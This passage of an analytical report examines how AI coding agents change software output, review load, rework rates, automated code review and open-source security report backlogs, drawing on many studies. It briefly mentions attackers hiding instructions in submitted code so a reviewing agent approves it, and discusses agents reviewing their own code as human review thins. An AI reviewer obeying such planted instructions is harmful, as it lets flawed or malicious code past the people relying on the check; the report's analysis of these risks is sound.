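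The Docker results raise a harder problem. Docker adopters show much the same decline from lines to releases as autocomplete users, and the researchers estimated θ and σ from autocomplete alone. Part of the pattern may reflect how these measures respond to any busy period. The researchers themselves describe the model as highly stylized and the estimates as suggestive, so the value of 0.25 shows at most that the layers complement each other strongly. Docker also raises doubts about the size of the final gain. If its 12 percent rise in releases were entirely due to busy people adopting new tools, the effect of interactive agents on releases would shrink from 20 percent to 8, which the data could not clearly distinguish from zero. (Docker probably does help people release software, so this correction is likely to be too large.)

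The counts of releases have weaknesses of their own:

- Only about one in eight of the agent adopters enter the estimate, because the method requires at least one release before adoption. Someone who used an agent to finish a first product does not count.
- The measure is the number of projects a developer has recently worked on that published a release that week. A developer who joins more projects can raise it without causing any additional release.
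- A release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. If teams publish on a fixed schedule, agents could add a great deal to each version without changing the count.

The first and third of these would hide a real gain, while the second would exaggerate it.

All the percentages are averages over developers, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 20 to 40. Less active developers had the largest percentage gains. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. Total output therefore grew by less than the averages suggest.

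Release gains also varied by tool. Developers who adopted Claude Code had 29 percent more releases. Those who adopted OpenAI's Codex opened 62 percent more pull requests themselves but had only 0.2 percent more releases. The margin of error on that last figure is about 8 percentage points, so the true change could be a small gain or a small loss. The adopters may have differed as much as the tools did, so this is not a fair comparison of the two products.

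The study covers only public projects. In November 2025 its method identified about 24 percent of the people using autonomous agents, though it captured 73 percent of those people's activity with the agents. The tools it covers were also improving quickly. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025. The coding data end in March 2026, so they can't show whether later models have eased the limits on review and release.

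### From releases to use

Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four app marketplaces. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents became common to about 100,000 in April 2026. New browser extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026, although that increase began before coding agents were widespread. On Google Play, new apps fell over a long period to about 42,000 a month in early 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw little change.

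Total use of new apps and extensions did not rise. The researchers measured it by adding up the ratings (for iPhone) or downloads (for Android and Chrome) that each month's new releases received in their first three months. These totals stayed roughly flat for iPhone and Android. They fell for Chrome, but they had been falling before agents arrived. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 percent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18 to 31 percent.

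The researchers offer two explanations but cannot distinguish between them with their data. The new apps may be worse, perhaps because testing and polishing still take human effort or because easier coding attracts weaker ideas. That would be another bottleneck in production. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited time for apps and a store can show them only so many. The limit would then lie outside the pipeline, as it did for Goldratt's plants once production had outgrown demand. Faster review would help in the first case only if it made the apps better, and in the second it would lead to more unused apps.

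Demirer and colleagues go further and argue that the new apps did not benefit users by matching their tastes more closely, because better-matched apps would have attracted at least a modest audience. This argument is less convincing, because an app written for a family or a small club may be worth a lot to eight people and never receive 10 ratings. The researchers acknowledge that ratings and downloads measure value poorly and that users may take more than three months to discover an app. App stores also leave out software that companies build for their own use, and the makers of such software usually know who wants it.

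### Other measurements of delivery

DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that higher AI adoption in the survey was associated with higher delivery throughput and lower stability, meaning that releases caused more trouble. The survey cannot establish that AI caused either change, and Google has an interest in the result because it sells AI coding tools. Still, the throughput finding does not support the idea that teams using AI typically finish less.

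The Faros AI data that showed a steep rise in review times also show higher throughput. According to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), completed tasks rose by 34 percent between the periods of lowest and highest AI use, and completed epics (larger pieces of planned work) per developer rose by 66 percent. Tasks involving code rose by 210 percent. Merged pull requests rose by only 16 percent, according to Faros' summary of the findings.

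Quality got worse over the same periods. Bugs per developer rose by 54 percent, and production incidents per pull request more than tripled. If developers merged 16 percent more pull requests each, incidents per developer roughly quadrupled. The number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31 percent, so some of the extra throughput may have come from skipping review.

Faros has a commercial reason to report problems that its customers need help to see, and the comparison has no control group. AI use has grown over time, so its effects can't be separated from those of other changes in these organizations. Teams may also have begun dividing their work into smaller tasks. Taken at face value, the figures show more finished work with more defects, but they do not measure how much of the extra work went into repairing earlier work.

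Of these sources, only CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, reports a decline in something close to finished work. Its *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) uses more than 28 million runs of customers' automated checks from September 2025. It compares runs on feature branches, where developers work on changes separately, with runs on the main branch, which holds the shared code that teams release. It reports how the figures for each differ from the year before.

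| Teams | Runs on feature branches | Runs on the main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15% | −7% |
| Top 10 percent | +49% | +1% |
| Top 5 percent | +85% | +26% |

Average activity across all branches rose by 59 percent, but the busiest teams accounted for much of that increase. The median team's activity rose on separate branches while it fell on the main branch. Only 70.8 percent of main-branch runs passed their checks, the lowest share in more than five years and down from around 85 percent in 2023 and 2024. If the median team's success rate fell by as much, its successful main-branch runs dropped by about a fifth, much more than the 7 percent drop in its total main-branch runs.

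However, CircleCI counts runs of automated checks. *More code, less delivery*, a critique of the report, points out that it doesn't count deployments or features that reached users. One run on the main branch may contain a single small change or a week's work, and changes have been getting larger. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports a 51 percent increase in the size of pull requests, so a team could merge 7 percent less often and still deliver more.

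CircleCI attributes the split between branches to AI but does not report which teams used it. The median may also have shifted because the company's mix of customers changed. The consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored the report, which ends by advertising a CircleCI product for the bottleneck it describes.

The decline did not continue. In its July 2026 update, CircleCI found that the median team's main-branch activity was flat from a year earlier, while feature-branch activity was up 8 percent. The main-branch success rate had recovered to 76.7 percent. The typical customer was therefore more active but had no visible gain in merged work, and the evidence for an actual fall comes from the September 2025 data. Researchers would have to track finished work inside firms to establish such a fall, so firm-level data like Chen and Stratton's are especially useful.

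## When faster output comes back for rework

Speeding up the writing stage can lower a team's output if it also raises the share of changes that reviewers send back. Someone, often the agent, fixes each returned change and resubmits it for another review, which it may also fail.

### The rework loop

Suppose reviewers return a quarter of the changes they review. Of 1,000 new changes, 250 come back after the first review. Of those, 62 or 63 fail the second, about 16 fail the third, and so on. By the time all 1,000 have passed, the reviewers have done about 1,333 reviews, or 1.33 for each finished change. In general, if a share p of reviews ends in a return,

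reviews per finished change = 1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

A team that can do C reviews a day therefore finishes at most C × (1 − p) changes a day.

| Share of reviews that end in a return | Reviews per finished change | Finished changes per day, from 10 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 13% | 1.15 | 8.7 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.0 |

If returns rise from 13 to 25 percent, finished work falls from 8.7 changes a day to 7.5, a drop of 14 percent. The reviewers are as busy as before, and a chart of completed reviews would show no difference.

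In the hypothetical software team, assume that repairs take authors almost no time. Before the agent, the team wrote 8 new changes a day and reviewers returned 13 percent of what they reviewed. Reviewers could manage the 9.2 reviews a day this required, so all 8 changes went out. If the agent writes 16 changes a day and the return rate stays at 13 percent, releases rise to 8.7 a day. If the return rate rises to 20 percent, the team releases 8 changes a day, the same as without the agent, and at 25 percent it releases 7.5.

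Worse drafts can overload reviewers even if the number of new changes stays the same. If reviewers send back 25 percent of the changes they review, 8 new changes a day require 10.7 reviews. The reviewers can do only 10, so the queue keeps growing.

The calculation assumes that each review fails independently and with the same probability, however often a change has come back before. If p is the share of all reviews that end in a return, the assumption hardly matters, because every other review finishes a change. It matters when the known figure is the share of pull requests that come back at least once, which researchers tend to measure. Suppose that share is 25 percent. If every returned change passed its second review, the team would finish 8.0 changes a day. If the returned changes were the hard ones, and half of those still unfinished failed each later review, the team would finish only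 6.7.

Second reviews may also be quicker, since the reviewer already knows the change. If they take half as long as first reviews, a rise in returns from 13 to 25 percent reduces output by 8 percent instead of 14.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The best evidence on rework inside companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which uses data from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. The data link coding activity on GitHub to tasks in Jira, a program for tracking work, and to records of which AI tools each firm used. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a November 14 revision that extends the data to August 2026 and covers 445 million events at 655 firms.

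The design is a staggered difference-in-differences. Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton can compare the change at firms that have adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that adopted later or never. If pull requests rise from 100 to 140 a month at an adopting firm and from 100 to 114 at the others, the method attributes 26 of the extra 40 to the agents.

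This can be read as causal only if, without agents, the adopters would have followed the same path as the late adopters and non-adopters. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects take much longer at some firms than at others, for reasons largely unrelated to growth. A firm that bought agents because it was about to launch a large product would violate the assumption. So would a firm whose new head of engineering bought agents and tightened code review in the same month.

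The design treats the whole firm as the adopter. In earlier work with Jellyfish data, Chen and Stratton dated adoption from the first use of a business license for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two AI coding tools. The estimates therefore average over heavy users of agents and people who don't use them at all, and are probably smaller than the effect on a regular user. But they also include burdens that agent users impose on their colleagues, which a study of individual users can miss.

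| Measure | Effect of agents, August version | Effect of agents, November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | no significant rise | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Commits also rose by 20 percent in the August version. The older AI assistants, such as autocomplete, had much smaller effects: 12 percent more lines, 9 percent more commits and 5 percent more pull requests. Of these, only the rise in commits was statistically significant.

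The abstract of the August paper confirms that reviews took longer, that a larger share of changes needed revision and that reviewers commented more. The sizes of these effects come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated. According to the article, the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes rose by 12 percentage points from 13 percent, "nearly doubling" in the paper's words. Pipeline Mag's figures for review time and comments are more credible because they are close to Woodruff's figures for the November version.

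The study measures finished work in Jira issues, which firms mark as resolved once the code is in use, and in epics. In the August version, neither rose significantly, though the estimates allowed for an increase in output of up to 12 percent. The November estimate of 13.7 percent is above that limit. The later data include newer agents, but the set of firms also changed, so better agents may not explain the higher estimate. In the November figures, the gain in resolved issues was a little under two-fifths of the gain in pull requests.

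If agents led firms to put more work into each issue, a count of issues would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton checked this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average prediction did not change. Firms also did not clearly use the gain to shrink their teams. The August estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total employment, but for engineers they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent.

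Neither version found a decline in finished work, even though returns for rework nearly doubled. Under the rework formula, such a rise cuts output by 14 percent only if reviewers have no spare time and their number stays the same, but firms added reviewers.

### Longer reviews and harder reviews

A longer review time doesn't necessarily mean more work for the reviewer. If an author submits a change at 5 p.m. on Friday and a colleague spends 15 minutes reading it before approving it at 10 a.m. on Monday, the review time is 65 hours. Pipeline Mag recounts Chen and Stratton's interview with a junior engineer on a project where the only person who could approve changes, a senior colleague, looked at the junior engineer's work about once a week. On such a project, each time a change was sent back for rework could add a week to the review time, even if the second review was quick.

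According to Woodruff, the November version divides elapsed time into two parts. Changes waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer to start, and active review took 58.5 percent longer. Total time rose 56.1 percent, less than either part, so it must include something else that grew more slowly, or the estimates must come from slightly different samples. Even active review time probably doesn't measure effort, because GitHub records when a reviewer comments or approves but not how long they spend reading, and part of the time between the first comment and approval goes to the author's corrections.

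Figures on labor are better evidence that effort rose. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton estimate that the labor firms devoted to review rose by 43.4 percent, while the labor devoted to coding fell by 22.7 percent. In the August version, the share of workers who did any reviewing rose by 14 percent. If reviewing capacity rose by the same amount, the hypothetical team could do 11.4 reviews a day. With a quarter of those ending in a return, it would finish 8.6 changes a day, close to the 8.7 it finished when 13 percent were returned. This may partly explain why output at real firms held up. However, a new reviewer may add less capacity than an experienced one, and many firms may have had reviewing time to spare before they adopted agents.

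Firms can't expand review as easily as they can add agents. In the November data, 82.8 percent of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Woodruff infers that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, which hiring can't change quickly. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues to improve at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Both figures depend on the model and on five years of assumed progress, so the large gap between them is more informative than either number.

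### More work or worse work

Agents can add to reviewers' workload by sending more changes or by sending changes that need more correction. An operator needs to know which is happening. Limiting the number of changes an agent submits helps with both problems, but better instructions and automated tests help mainly with the second.

The rise in pull requests is direct evidence of greater volume. Reviews also take longer to start. Queueing theory predicts this when more work arrives, but worse drafts would also cause it, because returned changes join the same queue.

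Volume alone doesn't explain why reviewers returned a larger share of pull requests or wrote more comments on each, since reviewers under pressure might be expected to comment less. The average size of a pull request did not change significantly, so reviewers didn't have much more to read in each one either. These results favor the explanation that agents' drafts are worse. Pipeline Mag goes further and argues that the bottleneck is the quality of the drafts rather than the number waiting for review, so adding reviewers may address the wrong cause.

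The arithmetic supports only a weaker conclusion. If each pass fails independently, a rise in the return rate from 13 to 25 percent increases the number of reviews per finished change by 16 percent. Pull requests also increase by 23 percent, so the total number of reviews needed rises by 43 percent (1.23 × 1.16 = 1.43), with volume accounting for more of the rise than quality. Counting reviews understates the effect of quality, though, because reviews with more comments probably take longer. Adding reviewers would help with either cause, since finished work is C × (1 − p) and more reviewers increase C, but each added reviewer would be less productive when drafts are poor.

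Studies of public projects provide separate evidence on quality:

- Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 agent-written pull requests after projects had merged them and compared them with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10 percent of human changes needed a fix, that would mean about 15 percent of agent changes.
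- Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 agent-written and 1,130 human-written pull requests meant to improve software performance. Projects merged 54.4 percent of the agents' and 73.3 percent of the humans'. If every one took a single review, ten reviews would yield about five merged agent changes or seven human ones.
- *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers had produced with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8 percent of them, but about 45 percent of those needed further changes first. It has no human comparison group, and the tools have improved since.

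Rework can therefore continue after approval. In 69.6 percent of the fixes to agents' work that Barnett verified, the agent that made the original change also made the fix. The people who approve changes still have to handle each fix as another pull request, and a team that counts merged pull requests would count the original change and its fix as two units of output.

Worse drafts do not necessarily mean worse software for users. Woodruff reports that the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer, as one would expect if reviewers were catching the extra errors. In that case, the bottleneck is partly a working safeguard. Faros' data did show more bugs per developer, but had no control group. Woodruff points out that bug reports don't measure outages and that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most.

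### Stricter rules and other explanations

Reviewers may have returned more changes because their standards rose. The junior engineer whom Chen and Stratton interviewed said the company began requiring a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Such a rule would lengthen waits and probably increase requests for changes, even if the drafts were no worse than before. This account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it doesn't show how common such rules are. The higher standard is also not fully separate from code quality, because the outages prompted it.

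If a firm adopts agents and a stricter review rule at about the same time, comparing it with firms that did neither can't separate the two effects. It would help to compare how often code written without AI was returned for rework at the same firms before and after adoption. If that rate also rose, it would suggest that standards had changed for everyone. Stricter review is a poor explanation for Barnett's finding of more fixes after merging, because reviewing agents' work more strictly would probably have led to fewer.

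Return rates depend on the reviewer as well as on the code. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. The reviews were hypothetical, and a project's needs can change after a merge, but a return rate of 13 percent could clearly change a good deal even if the drafts stayed the same. Inconsistent decisions also make it somewhat more realistic to assume that passes are independent, because a change may fail one review and pass the next partly by chance.

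Broader trends can also be mistaken for effects of agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) studied 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster and more permissive, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agents, so Awan attributes the change to wider shifts in practice. Chen and Stratton guard against this mistake by using comparison firms. Reviews became faster in open source but slower inside companies, so the findings for firms may not apply to volunteer projects.

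Commenting on a preliminary, 500-company version of Chen and Stratton's paper, Jellyfish suggests reasons other than review for the gap between code and finished work. Teams may be waiting for requirements or design decisions. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or cleaning up old code, and cautious firms may give AI only minor tasks. All of these could keep the number of resolved issues down, but none explains why reviewers began returning more changes. They are more plausible as additional causes than as alternatives to the review bottleneck.

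### What developers report

In *The Fast and Spurious*, Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 415 software practitioners recruited through 56 open-source communities, most of them with more than five years of experience. They asked how AI had affected different parts of the respondents' work and compared those who use it often or always with the rest. Frequent users reported finishing tasks faster and producing more, but they also reported a heavier code review burden and continued mental effort in checking AI output. In both groups, the median rating for each broad area of work fell within the range the researchers classed as no change.

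Some of the effort moves to a later part of the same person's job. One respondent wrote that AI gets the work 70 percent done within minutes, but the remaining 30 percent takes almost as long as the whole task once did, because AI code needs a thorough review. Another said the pressure to deliver more was growing simply because the tools exist. About 65 percent of frequent users and 63 percent of the others said work exhausted them.

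The survey relies on developers' accounts of their own work, and frequent AI users may differ from other developers in many ways. It also probably understates the work that shifts to colleagues. A developer who rarely uses AI but spends the day correcting other people's AI-written changes counts as an infrequent user, so the extra work makes the two groups look more alike. Chen and Stratton avoid this problem by comparing whole firms, since a change's author and its reviewer both count toward the same firm's results.

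## How overloaded reviewers respond

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied handled the extra pull requests partly by putting more people on review. A team that can't find enough reviewers can let the queue grow, check each change less carefully, hand some of the checking to software, or limit what comes in. Teams often drift into one of these responses. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, says this is how unreviewed merges rose in the Faros data. Reviewers couldn't keep up, so code was merged unread and people got used to it, though nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

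| Response | Main cost | Effect on the metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | Changes arrive late or go out of date | Throughput stays flat while review times rise |
| Check less | More defects reach users | Throughput rises and comments become rarer; the defects appear later, if anyone counts them |
| Automate the check | Some defects escape the tool, and false alarms take up time | Review coverage looks nearly complete if automated reviews count, and falls if only human ones do |
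| Restrict what comes in | Useful work waits outside or never arrives | Queues and review times stay short; the refused work appears nowhere |

A simple formula captures the trade-off between output and defects:

defects released per day = N × d × (1 − a) × (1 − s × h)

Here N is the number of changes released per day, and d is the share that contain a serious defect before anyone checks them. An automated reviewer catches a share a of those defects. People then read a share s of the changes and catch a share h of the defects that remain in them. The formula assumes that authors fix every defect caught and that the fixes need no second review.

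Suppose 10 percent of the hypothetical team's changes are defective, people catch 80 percent of the defects in what they read, and an automated reviewer catches 70 percent. The agent writes 16 changes a day, and people can read 10.

| Policy | Releases per day | Defects released per day |
|---|---|---|
| People read every change, and the queue grows | 10 | 0.20 |
| People read 10 changes, and the other 6 go in unread | 16 | 0.80 |
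| The tool checks all 16, and people also read 10 | 16 | 0.24 |
| The tool checks all 16, and people read none | 16 | 0.48 |

With both kinds of review, the team releases 60 percent more changes than people could have read, and hardly more defects. But the low defect count depends on people catching 80 percent of what the tool missed. If they overlook the same defects as the tool, 0.48 defects a day get through, and a chart of releases would not show the difference.

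### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure of progress was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's GitHub records and its usage logs for two AI coding tools, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

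The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI using the same kind of comparison as Chen and Stratton, but with individual developers instead of firms. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the gain grew with use to about 46 percent by April 2026. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't tell how much of it AI caused. Even the 46 percent is uncertain, because productive developers may have used the tools more. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at 14 and 18 percent, but neither was statistically significant at the usual level.

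Engineers apparently didn't split their work into smaller pieces to meet such a target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The engineers seem to have produced more code, but the researchers could not measure how useful it was.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Roughly, for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, 11 of them without human review, it came to handle 310, about 99 of them without human review.

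| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. Most of the additional pull requests went through with a silent approval, meaning one without comments, or with no human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. With twice as many changes to approve this way, reviewers probably gave each one less attention, though the figures don't prove it because a silent approval may follow a careful reading.

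The company's overall review times also understate the delays in human review. At the worst point in 2025, one pull request in ten took longer than about 66 hours from first commit to completion. That figure later fell, but the equivalent for pull requests on which a person commented peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes bypassed the slow queue, and late in the period the company began approving some automatically.

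### What merged pull requests and reverts leave out

The company's target counted each merged pull request as one unit, whether a colleague had spent an hour reviewing it or nobody had opened it. The metric rose with the volume of code and did not reflect the change in how people checked it. Lighter checking makes such a target easier to reach, because each change needs less of a reviewer's time before it counts. The target also did not account for cost. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

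He and colleagues looked for damage by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests after the surge than before it. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out other harms.

The fall in the share of changes reverted calls for caution, partly because the number of reverts rose. Reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times with AI use, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. A revert also happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to remove it. Engineers often repair the fault instead. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than any other kind. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones.

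The researchers tested whether people who had just merged an AI-written change then fixed more bugs than usual. In the following week, these people opened more bug fixes in the same repository, but also more new features, by almost the same margin. This is mildly reassuring, although the test misses repairs made by anyone else. Counting reverts and fixes also doesn't show whether code that works today will be hard to change next year, or whether fewer people understand the system.

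The company also differs from the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, where reviewers sent back a larger share of pull requests. At this company, changes labeled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion, but they went through no more rounds of revision than other changes. The drafts may have been better, or the reviewers may have asked for fewer changes. The company's generous AI budgets and many new repositories make it an unusually favorable place for coding agents, so other companies may see smaller gains.

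Developers elsewhere also report reviewing code less thoroughly. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at one large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who compared their current work with their work before AI-written code, 47 percent said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, and 19 percent said this happened less often. One interviewee said of developers submitting code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

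### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring human review for most changes. In this view, agents can already serve the purposes of review: finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge of the code and keeping colleagues aware of changes. They also cost less than developers, who spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review at large organizations.

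Monperrus thinks the usual compromise, where agents write code and people must approve it, is a dead end. AI-written code looks plausible and passes its tests, so people approve it without real scrutiny. As agents write faster, the review queue grows and reviews become more superficial. Monperrus would instead have an independent agent review each change. A person would step in only when the agent was unsure or the change was risky, for instance because it introduced a new architecture or touched regulated code.

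The rise in silent approvals at He and colleagues' company fits this prediction. But if people review badly because they have too much to read, sending them fewer changes would also help. Monperrus relied on earlier studies of AI review and ran no new experiment on whether agents can review alone. Better evidence on finding defects came a few months later.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 1,000 real pull requests from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The agent reviews the change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if the bug is among its first five findings. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9 percent of the bugs. Each review took about ten minutes and cost about $3. A model from five months earlier found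 47.7 percent.

Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, and the agent found 79.6 percent of those. It also found 64.2 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, which is strong evidence that automated review adds something. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would have caught 82.1 percent of all the bugs, compared with 50 percent for people alone. The 50 percent doesn't measure how good human reviewers are, because the benchmark was built with half its bugs from each group. Still, on this set of bugs, the agent alone would have let through 28 percent, compared with 18 percent for the agent and human reviewers together.

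Detection by the same agents dropped by up to 25.5 percent on 800 test cases from two very large company repositories. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed code, compared with 46 percent in the open-source cases. Finding the rest required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. Agents also missed more bugs in larger changes, which is a problem because AI tends to make changes larger. The models date from July 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have probably narrowed these gaps.

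The benchmark rewards agents for finding bugs but doesn't penalize them for false alarms, which also take up time. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the specific code edits that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 percent of those from people. But the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and the people 25,673, so developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. Somebody still had to read, reject or ignore the other 73,000 or so AI suggestions.

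### Whether automated review saves time

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects, compares reviews before and after each project began using AI reviewers. In projects that adopted agent reviewers gradually, review time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines of changed code. In projects that had used little AI before adopting agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9 days. It did not change significantly in projects that had rushed to adopt an earlier generation of AI reviewers.

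Dividing by lines of code makes the gain hard to interpret. If a two-day review covers 200 lines, the measure is 10 days per thousand lines. If AI doubles the length of the change, the measure drops to 5 even if the review still takes two days. But some of the improvement looks real, because reviews that lasted more than two days also became less common.

The study found no matching improvement in quality, but its measure of quality was weak. It counted warning signs in the review process, such as an empty description or a very large change. The difference came mainly from one warning sign, which is triggered when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that runs one AI tool on everything will trigger it automatically, so the result is weak evidence about whether more defects got through.

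People's behavior in the fastest reviews is more worrying. In 75 to 95 percent of the pull requests where an agent opened the review or several agents took part, the agents inspected the change and a person then added a single short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the fix. Gergely relays similar accounts in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. Some reviewers approve a change whenever the AI review has no real comments, while colleagues who still read carefully feel overloaded. In the defect formula, changes approved this way still count toward s, the share of changes people read, but h, the share of remaining defects those people catch, drops toward zero.

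Automated review has not clearly relieved the people who use it, either. At the company that Newman and colleagues surveyed, 82 percent of developers had used AI for reviewing, and most of them said it made their reviews faster and better. Yet they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than developers who hadn't used it, perhaps because the most overloaded developers were the most likely to try it. The survey can't show how they would have managed without AI, but it shows that widespread use had not removed the bottleneck. Respondents rated measures that move work back to the author higher, such as checking a change with AI before submitting it.

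### Agents that check their own work

An AI reviewer is most useful when it notices what the author overlooked, which is less likely if the same model wrote the change. Monperrus accepts that a model may fail to recognize the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write, and suggests using several independent agents or specialized security models. Monperrus also warns that an attacker could hide instructions in a submitted change to get the reviewing agent to approve it, and there is no complete defense against this so far.

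In a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47 percent said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. Kerner (2026) reports the results in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* and notes that CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits if buyers worry about agents reviewing their own code. The 47 percent figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because 82 percent said that people still reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. However, only 22 percent said their organizations tracked defects that reach production, so most of the others would have trouble telling whether their lighter checking had done any harm.

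In the open-source conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents rarely reviewed agent-written code, but when they did, the reviewer was the same agent that wrote the code in 94 percent of cases. There is little direct evidence on whether this matters. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third corrected it. The reviewer raised legitimate issues, but the average score on a set of programming tasks did not change significantly. An extra stage of automated checking can evidently add work without improving the final result.

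### Security flaws and the people who fix them

When an agent sends its output to another organization, that organization has to check it, and the agent's operator may never see the queue. Many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers, often volunteers, who have to read security reports, decide which are real and write the fixes.

A maintainer with H hours a week who spends t hours assessing each of R reports and f hours on each fix can complete

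fixes per week = (H − t × R) / f

provided that there are at least that many real flaws to fix. With 10 hours a week, one hour per assessment and four hours per fix, two reports lead to two fixes. If seven reports arrive and the maintainer assesses them all, only three hours remain, enough for three-quarters of a fix. Output falls even if every report is correct. A maintainer who stops assessing after two reports can still complete two fixes, but may leave the most serious flaw unread. Reports that come with a working fix reduce f and can raise output.

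The best public data on this come from Anthropic, which has used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 97 of them, according to its public ledger as quoted in Openwall (2026). By November 2, the totals had risen to 5,087 reports across 680 projects and 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). In a little over five months, maintainers produced at least 532 more patches while Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports, so the number of reports without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

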